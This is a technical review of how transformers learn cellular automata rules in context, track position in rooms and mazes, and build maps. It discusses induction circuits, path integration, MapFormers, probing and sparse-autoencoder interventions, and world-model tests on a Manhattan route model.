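Suppose the model has read steps 0 and 1 of the example and the first cell of step 2, and must now predict the second cell. Layer 1 gathers the 8th, 1st, 2nd and 3rd cells of step 1, whose states are 1, 0, 0, 1. The layer 2 query uses the last three, 001. The key at each earlier position uses the first three cells gathered there, which are that position's own neighbourhood. The query matches the keys at the 3rd and 6th cells of step 1, because both had 001 around them in step 0. Both became 1, so the head correctly predicts 1.

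This is the induction circuit, except that the tag is a neighbourhood instead of the preceding token. An ordinary induction head can use the current token directly as its query, but here layer 1 must assemble the query as well as the keys, so the circuit needs both query composition and key composition.

Layer 2 also has to ignore the first step, whose cells have no predecessors. Kazemian and colleagues give an example with eight cells that all start as 1, under a rule that turns everything to 0. After one new cell has appeared, the sequence contains one genuine example of 111 leading to 0. But each of the eight starting cells could gather 1s from its own step and look like an example of 111 leading to 1. The head would then give 1 a probability of 8/9, when the next cell should be 0. Their construction prevents this with a position signal that marks the first step so that layer 2 doesn't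 attend to it.

### From matches to probabilities

Some of the automata are random, so that a neighbourhood pattern determines only the probability of each next state. If pattern $c$ has occurred $n_c$ times so far, and state $y$ followed it $n_{c,y}$ times, the best prediction is

$$\hat P(y \mid c) = \frac{n_{c,y} + \alpha}{n_c + V\alpha},$$

where $V$ is the number of possible states. The number $\alpha$ describes how the experimenter draws the rules. With $\alpha = 1$, all possible probabilities for a pattern are equally likely in advance, and the formula becomes the add-one estimate that Edelman and colleagues used for Markov chains. With $\alpha$ near 0, rules are almost deterministic.

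In the small example above, two matches both led to 1, so with $\alpha = 1$ the probability of another 1 is $(2+1)/(2+2) = 3/4$. If we know the rule is deterministic, $\alpha$ goes to 0 and the two matches give a probability of 1, as would a single match.

A layer 2 head can compute this by attending equally to all the matches. An extra token at the start, with equal weight on every state, supplies the $\alpha$ terms, much as the start marker does in the Markov chain models. Kazemian and colleagues prove that the whole circuit can come as close to the formula as desired. They also prove that it can be exactly right for deterministic rules if the current pattern has occurred before.

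Random rules are harder for the circuit because the head has to attend equally to all the matching cells. Multiplying the matching scores by a larger number suppresses the cells that don't match. But if layer 1 has gathered the neighbours slightly imprecisely, the multiplication also magnifies small differences between the matching cells, so the head gives some of them more weight than others. This is harmless for a deterministic rule, since the matching cells all have the same next state.

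### Two ways to gather

The simplest way to gather the neighbours is to use one head for each routing cell. One head fetches the cell at offset −1, another fetches the cell at offset 0, and so on, and each writes the result into its own part of the residual stream. This takes four heads for the elementary automata and eight for the two-dimensional grid.

The other construction uses a single head that attends to all the routing cells at once. An attention head outputs a weighted average, which normally wouldn't preserve which state came from which cell. Kazemian and colleagues avoid this problem by putting only a label for a cell's place in its value vector and letting the cell's state affect only how much attention it receives.

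In the elementary case, four labels are enough. If the labels repeat every four cells around the ring, any four cells in a row have different ones. Suppose a cell in state 1 gets twice as much attention as a cell in state 0, and a reference token at the start gets as much as a cell in state 0. For the gathered states 1, 0, 0, 1, the relative weights are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1 for the reference, which add up to 7. Ignoring the small amount of attention that goes elsewhere, the head outputs

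$$\tfrac27,\ \tfrac17,\ \tfrac17,\ \tfrac27 \quad\text{under the four labels, and}\quad \tfrac17 \quad\text{for the reference.}$$

The MLP then assigns each label a state of 1 if its share is above one and a half times the reference share, and 0 if it is below. The reference is necessary because the total of 7 depends on the states, so a share of 2/7 does not determine a state by itself. Finally, the MLP uses the position table to match each label to its offset and sorts the states by offset.

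Although this construction is designed around induction, the MLP does part of the gathering, so attention does not have to do all of it.

### Why a larger grid does not need wider position vectors

A larger grid has more positions to tell apart, so one might expect its position vectors to need more dimensions. The constructions avoid this by treating a position as an angle. On a ring of $W$ cells, cell $z$ has the two coordinates

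$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi z}{W},\ \sin\frac{2\pi z}{W}\right),$$

like the hand of a clock with $W$ hours. To find the cell $\delta$ places further on, a head turns the query's hand by $\delta$ hours and takes its dot product with the hand of each key $z'$:

$$\text{score} = \cos\frac{2\pi(z + \delta - z')}{W}.$$

The score is 1 at the right cell and lower everywhere else. A clock has no edge, so the joined ends of the ring need no special treatment.

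Each further spatial dimension needs another clock, and one more clock picks out the previous time step. Including the mark for the first step, each position needs 5 numbers in one dimension and 7 in two, whatever the size of the grid. A shared head may need more because it must favour several cells at once, but the number still depends only on the neighbourhood and the number of dimensions.

Larger rings need larger weights. On a ring of 16 cells, the correct cell's score is higher than that of the cell next to it by $1 - \cos(2\pi/16) = 0.076$. On a ring of 32, the difference is 0.019. To keep attention on the correct cell, the construction has to multiply the scores by at least 95 in the first case and 420 in the second. Most of that increase comes from the smaller gap, and the rest comes from other differences between the two experiments.

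Some transformers have no position table, and instead add a bonus to the attention score that depends only on how far back a token is. Kazemian and colleagues prove that no single layer of this kind can reliably pick out the routing cells on a grid with joined edges. Take the ring of eight again, with a separator between steps:

- At the 1st cell of step 2, one routing cell is the 8th cell of step 1, which is 2 tokens back. The token 15 back belongs to step 0. The bonus for 2 must therefore be larger than the bonus for 15.
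- At the 7th cell of step 2, one routing cell is the 1st cell of step 1, which is 15 tokens back. The token 2 back belongs to the current step. The bonus for 15 must therefore be larger than the bonus for 2.

The theorem doesn't cover rotary position encoding, which most language models use. This method rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their place in the sequence. But Guo and Liu (2026) found a similar problem with it in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*. They trained a two-layer transformer on the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, using an 8×8 grid with joined edges. With ordinary rotary encoding, the model predicted eight steps without error in only 39.1% of tests, and 95% of its mistakes were in the 28 cells along the border. Encoding the row and column separately raised the share of error-free tests to 100%, as did using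 a learned position table.

### Tests on new rules

Kazemian and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 50 million sequences for each of several kinds of automaton, then tested them on rules absent from training. For the elementary automata, they also excluded mirror images of the test rules and versions that swap 0 and 1 from the training set. This left 203 rules for training and 25 for the final test.

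In the deterministic tests, the model read the first few steps and then continued the sequence from its own predictions. In the random tests, each sequence had freshly drawn probabilities, and the researchers compared the model's predictions with the count-based formula using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. For example, predicting 0.66 when the formula gives 0.70 is a divergence of about 0.004 nats.

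| Automaton | Neighbourhood patterns | Cells correct, deterministic rules | Divergence from the formula, random rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two states | 8 | 99.99–100% | 0.0019–0.0044 |
| One dimension, three states | 27 | 100% | 0.0004–0.0026 |
| Two dimensions, two states | 32 | 99.99–100% | 0.0013–0.0038 |

The ranges cover two architectures, one for each way of gathering. The models also did well on whole sequences, which is a stricter test than accuracy per cell. A model that gets 99.9% of cells right would still make at least one mistake in about two in five sequences of 512 cells if its errors were independent. Given the true history, these models predicted every scored cell correctly in at least 99.89% of the deterministic tests. When a model continues a sequence from its own predictions, its history matches the true one until its first mistake, so nearly all the continuations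 must have been perfect too. The continuations were fairly short, at 96 to 144 cells.

On random rules, the models were further from the true probabilities than from the formula, with divergences of about 0.02 to 0.09 nats. This is expected of a model that counts well, since a short sequence gives only a rough estimate of the true probabilities.

### Inside the trained models

These results show that the models infer new rules, but the models may infer them without matching. The averaging circuit that Gibson and colleagues studied could also predict new Markov chains, so Kazemian and colleagues looked directly for the gathering and matching steps.

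The attention largely matched the constructions. In a model processing Rule 110, layer 1 attended mainly to the four routing cells of the previous step, and layer 2 attended mainly to earlier cells with the matching pattern. A model that averaged over the context would instead spread its attention across all the patterns.

They then masked the routing cells or the matching cells for each prediction by setting the attention to them to zero and rescaling the rest. Accuracy fell in all three kinds of automaton. Masking the same number of randomly chosen cells had little effect, so the models depended on these positions in particular.

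Linear probes gave evidence about the order of the steps. One probe could read the neighbourhood pattern from the residual stream after the layer 1 attention in models with a head for each offset, and after the layer 1 MLP in models with a shared head, as the two constructions predict. Another could read the count-based probabilities after the layer 2 attention. The researchers fitted the probes on one set of rules and tested them on another.

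These results are strong evidence for a gathering step followed by a matching step, but weaker evidence that the trained weights work like either construction in detail. The masking shows that the models need to read from certain cells, though any model that predicts the automaton has to get the states of neighbouring cells from somewhere. The study doesn't include a more specific test, which would change the gathered pattern inside the network, say from 001 to 110, and check whether layer 2 switches to cells that match the new pattern.

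The architectures also helped to produce the result. Kazemian and colleagues gave the first kind of model one layer 1 head per routing cell and no MLP in that layer. They gave the second kind a single layer 1 head and an MLP. Both kinds had one head in layer 2. With so few parts, a model has few other ways to solve the task, so the stage at which a probe first succeeds partly follows from the design. The models for the two-dimensional grid did have spare width, with residual streams of 512 or 1,024 dimensions, while 30 are enough for the construction with one head per offset.

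### What the weights store and what the prompt supplies

The models learned the fixed neighbourhood in training as a structural prior, which they could store in the position table and the layer 1 attention weights. Layer 2 infers the rule from the examples in the prompt.

The stored layout is specific to one grid, because the position table has an entry for each place in the sequence and the distances in the sequence depend on row length. Kazemian and colleagues trained separate models to show longer runs on a ring of 64 cells. Their result that the vectors need not become wider does not mean that a model trained on a small grid will work on a large one. These models also did not have to discover an unknown layout from the prompt, unlike models in a navigation task where every maze is different.

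An earlier sign that transformers can recover a grid came from image recognition. The original Vision Transformer, introduced by Dosovitskiy and colleagues in 2021, cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Its position table also starts without any geometry, but Kazemian and colleagues note that after training it reflects the rows and columns of the image. Training on spatial data can therefore put a layout into the weights, but this doesn't show that an induction circuit uses the layout, since a network that classifies images doesn't need to look for earlier matches.

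Whether the circuit that predicts the automata counts as a world model depends on which part of the world it is supposed to model. It uses the correct neighbourhood, which is a real feature of the process and is not written in the tokens. But it need not contain the whole rule, because each prediction retrieves only the table entry it needs from the past cases in the prompt. These experiments also do not test whether a network can track a hidden state, because the prompt includes the previous step, which shows the automaton's full state.

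### Predicting several steps at once

Looking up one entry at a time is enough if the model writes out every step. To skip steps, the model would also have to apply the rule to cells it has not written down. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) tested both abilities in a four-layer transformer that could read the whole input in both directions. Each row had 20 cells, and each new state depended on five cells. The test rules were again new to the model.

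The model predicted 96% of the cells in the next row correctly. Accuracy fell to 80% when it had to skip one row and predict the one after, and to below 75% when it had to skip two or three. Even models that received the rule got only about 75% right when they skipped two or three rows, so failure to infer the rule cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy.

Depth seems to have been one of the limits on how far ahead the models could predict. When Burtsev trained models to predict four future rows in parallel, they needed at least 2 layers to predict the first row accurately, 4 for the second, 7 for the third and 10 for the fourth. A gathering layer and a matching layer would account for the 2 layers needed for the first row, though Burtsev did not look for a circuit. Training a model to output the rule as well as the next row also improved its predictions of later rows. This suggests that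 an explicit representation of the rule is more useful for planning than for predicting one step at a time.

Kazemian and colleagues report higher accuracy for single steps, but the comparison is not controlled. They used about 50 times as many training sequences and selected test sequences in which every neighbourhood pattern had already occurred.

### When the gathering fails or there is no match

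Guo and Liu give reason to doubt that ordinary transformers learn this circuit reliably. Their automata also had two dimensions, but a cell's next state depended on its own state and on how many of its eight neighbours were black. A model saw eight steps on an 8×8 grid and had to predict the next eight, and a test counted as passed only if all 512 cells were right. On new rules, the average pass rates over three training runs were:

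| Transformer | As trained | With each cell's previous neighbourhood added to its token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 25.8% | 99.9% |
| 4 layers | 85.6% | 99.9% |
| 6 layers | 37.3% | not reported |
| 8 layers | 52.7% | not reported |

Adding the neighbourhood does part of the gathering for the model, and even the two-layer model then almost always succeeded. The difficulty was therefore mainly in learning to gather, rather than in matching or in the number of layers. Some runs never got beyond a strategy that ignored the examples in the prompt, even with longer training. Edelman and colleagues saw a similar long plateau before statistical induction heads formed, but here some models never left it.

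It is not clear why the two-layer models of Kazemian and colleagues did so much better. Their neighbourhoods were smaller, with 8 routing cells in two dimensions compared with 12 for this automaton, and their two-dimensional models were at least eight times as wide. They also report one trained model for each setting and architecture, so their results don't show how often training fails.

Both studies chose their main test sequences so that the answer was always in the prompt. Guo and Liu found that without this selection, a third of their sequences would have required a prediction for a situation that had not yet occurred. In Kazemian and colleagues' experiments, the selection also excluded rules that rarely produce all the patterns, such as those that quickly turn the whole grid to one state. If a pattern has no match, their formula gives every state the same probability, and no method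 can do better given how they draw random rules.

A model can do better if the rules have something in common. Guo and Liu designed one test so that black and white cells with the same number of black neighbours always had opposite outcomes when that number was three or four. To predict a case it had not seen, the model had to find the case with the other colour and the same number of black neighbours, then reverse its outcome. The weights could store this regularity because it held in every rule.

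One of their models had an input layer that stored each past situation together with its outcome. With a single attention lookup, it was always right when the prompt contained a match, but it passed only 71.5% of these harder tests. With four lookups in succession, it passed 99.5%. Stacking lookups helped the model go beyond recall and combine a case from the prompt with an assumption stored in the weights. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) studies a different version of this problem, in which training hides the outcomes of some patterns and a model can learn them only from their effects on later steps.

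## Transformers trained across many rooms and mazes

In a cellular automaton written out row by row, a token's place in the sequence determines which cell it describes, so a position table can store the whole layout. But when someone explores a building, the hundredth thing they see could be in any room, depending on their route, so a network that predicts the next observation has to work out the explorer's location from the moves so far.

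Researchers study this by training transformers on many rooms or mazes with the same kind of geometry but different contents, and testing them on new ones. These models can store in their weights only what the rooms or mazes have in common, such as how moves combine, and have to get the rest from the prompt. A model trained on a single city, like the Manhattan model that Beckmann and colleagues examined, can instead store every street.

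### Looking up a place instead of a token

*Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) illustrates the problem with a short walk. The walker sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig, and then goes west. An ordinary induction head can't predict what comes next, because the walker has never gone west from the pig. But going north, east, south and west leads back to the start, so the walker will see the cat again.

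A network can get this right by adding up the moves, which neuroscientists call path integration. If $p_t$ is the position at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the next move,

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + a_t.$$

| Step | Move | Position (east, north) | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (0, 0) | cat |
| 2 | north | (0, 1) | dog |
| 3 | east | (1, 1) | frog |
| 4 | south | (1, 0) | pig |
| 5 | west | (0, 0) | ? |

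An attention head can use these positions as queries and keys, and the observations as values. At step 5 the query is (0, 0), which matches the key at step 1, so the head copies "cat".

The clocks that located cells in the automata can do the matching here too. Give each position one clock for east–west and one for north–south, and let each step turn a hand by 60 degrees. The score between two positions is the sum of the cosines of the two angles between their hands. If the head multiplies the scores by 10 before the softmax, the attention at step 5 is:

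| Earlier observation | Distance from the walker | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | none | 2.0 | 0.987 |
| dog | one step | 1.5 | 0.007 |
| frog | one step each way | 1.0 | below 0.001 |
| pig | one step | 1.5 | 0.007 |

These clocks repeat every six steps, so the head would confuse places six steps apart. A larger room needs slower clocks, or several that run at different speeds.

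The head still matches and copies, as in induction, but it matches on a position the network has computed and copies the observation stored there instead of the token that follows a match. Every route to a place produces the same key. A map needs this property when the same object appears in several places, because the last token then doesn't determine where the walker is. The lookup cannot predict what is in a place the walker has never visited, so researchers usually score only return visits.

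### Position codes that resemble grid cells

Whittington and colleagues were interested in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular location. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many locations that form a regular pattern. To relate these to transformers, they made three changes to the architecture:

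- The queries and keys depend only on position, through the same weights, and the values depend only on the observation.
- The query comes from the current position, while the keys and values come from earlier steps.
- The network computes each position code $e_{t+1}$ from the previous one and the action taken, using a learned matrix $W_a$ for each action $a$ and a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$e_{t+1} = \sigma(e_t W_a).$$

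The matrices initially contain no geometry. Whittington and colleagues trained the model on many environments with the same grid structure and a random object at each location. Neighbouring objects were therefore unrelated, so the model had to rely on how moves combine to predict the result of an untried step.

Many of the learned position codes resembled grid cells, and others resembled band cells, which fire in stripes. The attention weights behaved like place cells, because each responded to one stored memory and therefore to one location. The arrangement of these locations changed unpredictably between environments. The model also learned to predict the next observation after taking a new link to a place it had already visited, as in the walk above.

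It needed far fewer training examples for this than the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, an earlier model of the hippocampus by Whittington and others. The two are mathematically close. The older model represents each combination of place and observation as a vector $p_\tau$ and stores them all in one matrix, $M = \sum_\tau p_\tau^{\top} p_\tau$. A query $q$ then retrieves

$$qM = \sum_\tau (q \cdot p_\tau)\, p_\tau,$$

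which is attention without the softmax.

Errors build up when a network adds many moves, so the model also looked up where it had been when it last saw the current object and used this to correct its estimate of its position. Training penalized disagreement between the path-integrated position and the corrected one. The model stored each combination of place and object only once, because otherwise the places it visited often would have attracted more attention.

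This study did not identify an induction circuit in a trained network. Lookup by position was built into the architecture, and the model learned the effect of each move during training. The inputs also specified which signals were moves. The result shows that grid-like codes are a good solution once place and content are separate, but not that an ordinary transformer would separate them.

### Learning what each token does to position

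Because each position code depends on the previous one, Whittington and colleagues' model has to compute them one at a time. This gives up a major advantage of transformers, which process all the tokens of a training sequence in parallel. Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, solve the problem by representing every move as a rotation. To combine rotations in a plane, one only has to add their angles, and a computer can calculate all the running totals in parallel. Between tokens $j$ and $i$, a clock turns by

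$$\theta_{j \to i} = \omega \sum_{t=j}^{i-1} \Delta_t,$$

where $\omega$ is the clock's learned speed and $\Delta_t$ is an amount of movement that the network computes from token $t$.

Rotary position encoding is the special case in which every token turns the clock by the same amount, so it measures distance in tokens. A MapFormer can instead measure displacement in the room. In the walk above, "west" comes seven tokens after "cat", but the displacement between the two is zero.

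The researchers did not label which tokens were moves, but after training, the network assigned almost no movement to objects and opposite movements to opposite directions.

They trained the models on random walks over grids 64 cells wide, where half the cells were empty and the rest contained one of 16 objects. They then varied the length of the walks, the size of the grid and the share of empty cells. Here are the accuracies on return visits for standard transformers and for the version of MapFormer that rotates queries and keys:

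| Model | Layers | Training conditions | Shorter walks, smaller and fuller grids | Longer walks, larger and emptier grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, rotary encoding | 1 | 46% | 52% | 39% |
| Standard transformer, rotary encoding | 4 | 82% | 87% | 68% |
| MapFormer, one number per move | 1 | 66% | 74% | 62% |
| MapFormer, two numbers per move | 1 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The third row is what we would expect if the model relies on path integration, because one number cannot represent movement in two independent directions. On a one-dimensional track, one number was enough for perfect accuracy. Rambaud and colleagues also built a version with separate attention scores for position and content. Its accuracy was perfect with only the position scores, but 16% or lower with only the content scores.

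One layer can do this because the running total in a MapFormer gives every key information about all the moves so far, much as a previous-token head gives keys information about earlier tokens in an induction circuit. The proof that a one-layer transformer has to be very large to perform induction assumes that each key depends only on one token and its position, so it doesn't apply here. Rambaud and colleagues didn't look for an induction circuit, and their one-layer models had no earlier head that could form one. Path integration was built into the architecture, but the models learned from the data which tokens were moves and what each move did.

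The standard transformer with four layers did well for a model without built-in path integration. Its drop from 82% to 68% suggests that what it learned was partly specific to the training conditions. The study doesn't show whether a larger model or longer training would close the gap. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) found a similar weakness in a conventional transformer tested on unseen mazes, where accuracy fell as the mazes grew and the predictions reached further ahead. Adding a spatial memory improved the results. However, *Path Integration and Object-Location Binding Emerge in an Action-Conditioned Predictive Sequence Network* (2026) reports that a network learned to track its position and link objects to locations when trained only to predict observations from actions.

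Adding angles works only if the order of the moves doesn't matter. Order doesn't matter on an open grid, but it does in a family tree, where your mother's brother is not your brother's mother. MapFormers can represent such relations with more general matrices, but then they have to multiply the matrices in order and lose the parallel computation. In a 12-layer language model, the method lowered perplexity slightly, from 19.14 to 18.79. It didn't clearly improve results on a test of grammar, so the gain probably didn't come from a better representation of sentence structure.

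### Extracting a map from a transformer

A transformer might predict observations in a room well without containing a map usable for planning a route. Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, using rooms of 15 by 20 cells with only four colours, so it was hard to infer a location from its colour. One patch of 4 by 4 cells also appeared twice.

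Their model is a four-layer transformer with a bottleneck near the end. After each observation, the model replaces the transformer's output vector with the closest of 1,000 learned codes. A small network then predicts the next colour from this code and the next action. The history can affect the prediction only through the code, so the model has to use whatever the codes represent.

To build a map, the researchers counted how often each action led from one code to another and kept the frequent transitions. The codes became the nodes of a graph and the transitions became its edges. An ordinary shortest-path program could then plan on it. For comparison, they had a standard transformer imagine 100 random walks and look for one that seemed to reach the target. Both methods had to improve on a long route that the walker had already taken:

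| Model | Next colour correct | Found a better route | Length of better routes, relative to the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% | 16.8 |
| Bottleneck, trained to predict one step | 98.9% | 6.6% | 1.0 |
| Bottleneck, trained to predict three steps | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.0 |

All three models predicted the next colour almost equally well, but the two bottleneck models had very different maps. If the neighbours of two places have the same colours, a model that predicts only one step ahead can use one code for both. The resulting graph contains shortcuts that don't exist in the room. Predicting three steps ahead forces the codes to distinguish more places. The same issue arises with belief states, which can contain distinctions that make no difference to the next token.

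The standard transformer's poor routes are weak evidence that it had no map. Simulating random walks is a bad way to plan even with a perfect model of the room, and Dedieu and colleagues did not probe the standard transformer for the walker's position.

At the start of a walk, the model used many rare codes, which seemed to represent uncertainty about the location. As it gathered evidence, it switched to a set of common codes. By the 30th observation, its predictions were more than 99.5% accurate.

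In those experiments, each model learned one room. Dedieu and colleagues then trained models on up to 10,000 smaller rooms and tested them on new ones. With more than 5,000 training rooms, both the standard transformer and the bottleneck model predicted new rooms almost perfectly. The bottleneck model also produced accurate maps of the new rooms, and the external program used these maps to find short routes. An ordinary transformer can learn to predict new rooms without built-in path integration, at least when the rooms are small and similar.

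All the rooms had the same arrangement of cells into four groups, and differed only in which four of 30 colours filled the groups. That allows 657,720 rooms but only one underlying map, which the model could store in its weights. The training targets also used labels from 1 to 4 instead of colours, which encouraged the model to reuse its codes in every room. The researchers chose the bottleneck and the three-step objective, but the transformer learned from data how to track position. They did not look for induction heads, so it remains unclear how the transformer did this.

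### Templates with slots

If only the colours change between rooms, a model can keep its map and just work out which colour goes where. In *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*, Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues (2023) propose that much of in-context learning works this way, with the model retrieving a template it learned in training and then binding the items in the prompt to the template's slots.

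They demonstrate the idea in a clone-structured causal graph, which is not a transformer. It has hidden states and two tables of probabilities. One table gives the chance of moving from one hidden state to another after an action, and the other shows which observation each hidden state produces. Several hidden states can produce the same observation, so the model can distinguish two identical patches of carpet by what surrounds them. In a new room with the same layout, the model keeps the first table and changes only the second.

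It uses prediction errors to select what to change. If it confidently predicted an observation and was right, it leaves the hidden state unchanged. If it confidently predicted something else, it may bind the new observation to that state and to all others in the same slot.

The same method works for operations on lists. Suppose the model has learned templates for reversing a list and for shifting every item one place forward, and the prompt contains a list of unfamiliar symbols with its output:

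[a b c d] → [d c b a]

The brackets and the length fit both templates. If the operation is reversal, the first slot holds "a" in both the input and the output, and the other slots also match. If it is a shift, the output lists the slots in the order 4, 1, 2, 3, so the first slot would have to hold both "a" and "c". The bindings therefore fit reversal better, and the model can apply it to the next list.

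Swaminathan and colleagues trained these graphs on 13 list and matrix operations and tested them on symbols absent from training. Graphs with enough hidden states could infer the operation from one example and apply it to a new input. Without rebinding, the graphs did not identify the right template from one example. A separate test required only recognizing which of five familiar sources had produced a text. Retrieval was enough for this task, but it failed on sources that were not in the training data.

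Swaminathan and colleagues conjecture that transformer layers contain templates that combine position and content, and that the best match to the prompt controls what attention copies. A graph has to change its table for each prompt, but attention could do the binding with fixed weights. A head could look up what filled the same slot earlier in the prompt, much as the head in the walk looks up what was at the same position. Tang and colleagues found a circuit that works in a similar way, matching colours to the positions of their letters. But the experiments with graphs didn't identify an induction circuit or any other transformer mechanism. The graph was designed with slots and learned the templates from data.

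### Maps that form as the prompt gets longer

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) studied the internal workings of a three-layer, GPT-2-style transformer with no components designed specifically for spatial tasks. Each prompt recorded an exploration of a new environment as a series of transitions, each with a state, an action, the next state and any reward. The prompt ended with a query state, and the model had to output the best action for reaching the reward from there. During training, it received the correct actions.

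One set of environments was 5-by-5 grids in which each cell's appearance was a random vector. The appearances and the reward's location changed between environments. After a single visit to the reward during exploration, the model usually took nearly the best route. When exploration had reached the reward only by a roundabout path, the model took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random actions.

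With only one transition in the prompt, the model's representations of the query states had no visible spatial order. After 250 transitions, a two-dimensional projection of them looked like the grid. The match was closest in the second layer and hardly depended on whether the prompt contained a reward. Representations of the same cell also became more similar across environments, even though the cell looked different in each.

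Nearby cells looked somewhat similar in the main experiments, which could have supplied part of the map. However, the representations matched the grid better as the prompt grew, and giving cells unrelated appearances did not change the results much.

Fang and Rajan propose that the model solves the grid in three steps:

1. It connects neighbouring transitions and assigns positions to the states.
2. It calculates the direction from the query state to the reward.
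3. It chooses an action that goes in that direction.

By the second layer, a linear probe could recover the query state's position to within about one cell, as well as the direction of the reward. Masking the query's attention to transitions near the query state or the reward hurt performance in the second layer, but not in the first or third. Masking transitions along the route between the query state and the reward had little effect, so the model doesn't seem to plan by tracing the route when it makes a decision.

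The representations were less precise in the second set of environments, which were tree-shaped mazes. They reflected the overall branching of the tree better than the location of each junction. But the task allows a shortcut, because the best move is to go up to the parent unless the current state is on the path from the root to the reward. In a full tree with seven levels and 127 states, only six states require a move down to a child.

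Suppose the root has children A and B, A has children C and D, and the reward is at D. The model can mark the transitions between the root and A, and between A and D, as part of the path. If the query state is A, the model finds a marked transition to D and takes it. If the query state is C, the model finds no marked transition and moves up to A.

The markings are intermediate results, stored in the same positions as the transitions. The query comes last in the prompt and earlier positions cannot read later ones, so the model has to mark the path before it receives the query. Fang and Rajan could decode from each transition whether it was on the path. Decoding improved in earlier layers for transitions near the reward or far from it, and only in later layers for those in between.

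They then restricted the final layer's attention to particular transitions. The model performed just as well when this layer could attend only to the marked transitions that contained the query state, in either direction, but worse when it could attend only to unmarked ones. This is good evidence that the model does part of its computation in advance and retrieves the result later.

The model learned these maps and markings from the training data, since the architecture had no built-in position codes for rooms or path integration. The study did not identify an induction circuit. The model might connect two transitions by matching the end state of one with the start state of the other, which would resemble induction. The evidence for this matching is that first-layer attention was mostly between transitions close together in the room, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Fang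 and Rajan also did not alter the decoded positions to see whether the action changed, so the evidence that the model uses its map of the grid is less direct than the evidence about which transitions it reads.

### Assembling a maze from its connections

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) provide such an intervention for a different task in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. Each prompt gave a maze as a shuffled list of connections, followed by a start and a target, and the transformer had to write out the path. Each connection took four tokens: a cell, a connecting symbol, the neighbouring cell and a semicolon. Of the two six-layer models they studied, the one with a learned position table solved 96.6% of mazes and the one with rotary encoding solved 94.3%.

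In both models, first-layer heads gathered each connection at its semicolon by attending to the two cells it joins, one and three tokens back. In the model with a position table, three of the eight heads did this, dividing the cells as if the maze were a chessboard. One attended mainly to black squares, another to white squares, and the third mostly supplemented the second. Every connection joins a black square to a white one, so this division lets the heads collect both ends.

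*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) credits Nolte and colleagues with finding "adjacency heads" in transformers that solve mazes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues had also used probes earlier to recover maze connections, but they could not find features that changed the model's behaviour. Spies and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. The researcher does not have to specify in advance what the features represent.

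The rotary model had one feature for each connection. The model with a position table used two, one specific to the connection and one active at semicolons in general. This may explain why the earlier interventions failed, since a direction found by a probe could have mixed the two. Spies and colleagues also replaced the output of each gathering head with its average over mazes that lacked a given connection. The features for that connection weakened, and the attention patterns had correctly indicated which heads were responsible for which parts of the maze.

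Next, they switched features on and off. Adding the feature for a connection could make the model take a path through a wall, as if the connection were there. This worked in 35% of cases in the model with a position table, even though that model failed when the prompt listed more connections than it had seen in training. Its activations could therefore represent more connections than the model could handle in a prompt.

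Adding connections worked better than removing them. This comparison is uninformative for the model with a position table, because the removal tests used prompts too long for it to handle. For the rotary model, Spies and colleagues suggest that the presence of a connection may matter more than its absence. Later layers may also have recovered a deleted connection from the original cell tokens, which the intervention left in place.

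These features at least partly pass both tests for a world model, because researchers can recover the connections from them and changing them changes the path. The transformers had standard architectures and learned this organisation from data. But the task gave them more information than the navigation tasks did. Every cell had its own token, which meant the same thing in all mazes, and the prompt listed every connection, so the model had to assemble the map but not infer it from a walk.

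Like previous-token heads, the gathering heads read from fixed distances back and write what they find into a later position. An induction circuit would also need a later head that matches on this information. Spies and colleagues did not trace how the later layers turn the connections into a path, so they identified a possible first half of such a circuit but not the second. In the tree model that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, deduction heads built the path by looking up one connection after another.

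## Transformers trained on one city map or on planetary orbits

Unlike a model that receives a new maze with each prompt, a model trained on a single city has to store any map in its weights, because the prompt hardly describes the streets. Two research groups examined the same transformer, trained on routes through Manhattan, and reached very different conclusions about its map.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

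*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents Manhattan as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, followed by a list of compass directions such as "N, NW, E", but doesn't name the intersections along the way.

The researchers built three training sets from the origins and destinations of real taxi rides. One contained shortest routes, another routes that were shortest under randomly varied traffic, and the third 91 million random walks. They trained a separate transformer on each.

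All three models did well on the usual tests. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new origin-destination pairs were valid, and nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal moves. A linear probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks, and any column with space left is a legal choice. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different boards may have the same legal moves for hundreds of turns.

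The Myhill–Nerode theorem about finite automata suggests a better test. It implies that two states are really different only if some sequence of moves is valid from one and invalid from the other. Two routes that lead to the same place should therefore allow exactly the same continuations. The compression test checks this:

1. The experimenter chooses two routes of equal length that end at the same intersection and have the same destination.
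2. The model generates 30 continuations of the first route.
3. The experimenter attaches each continuation to the second route and reads off the probability that the model gives to every token.
4. The pair fails if any of these probabilities is below 1%.

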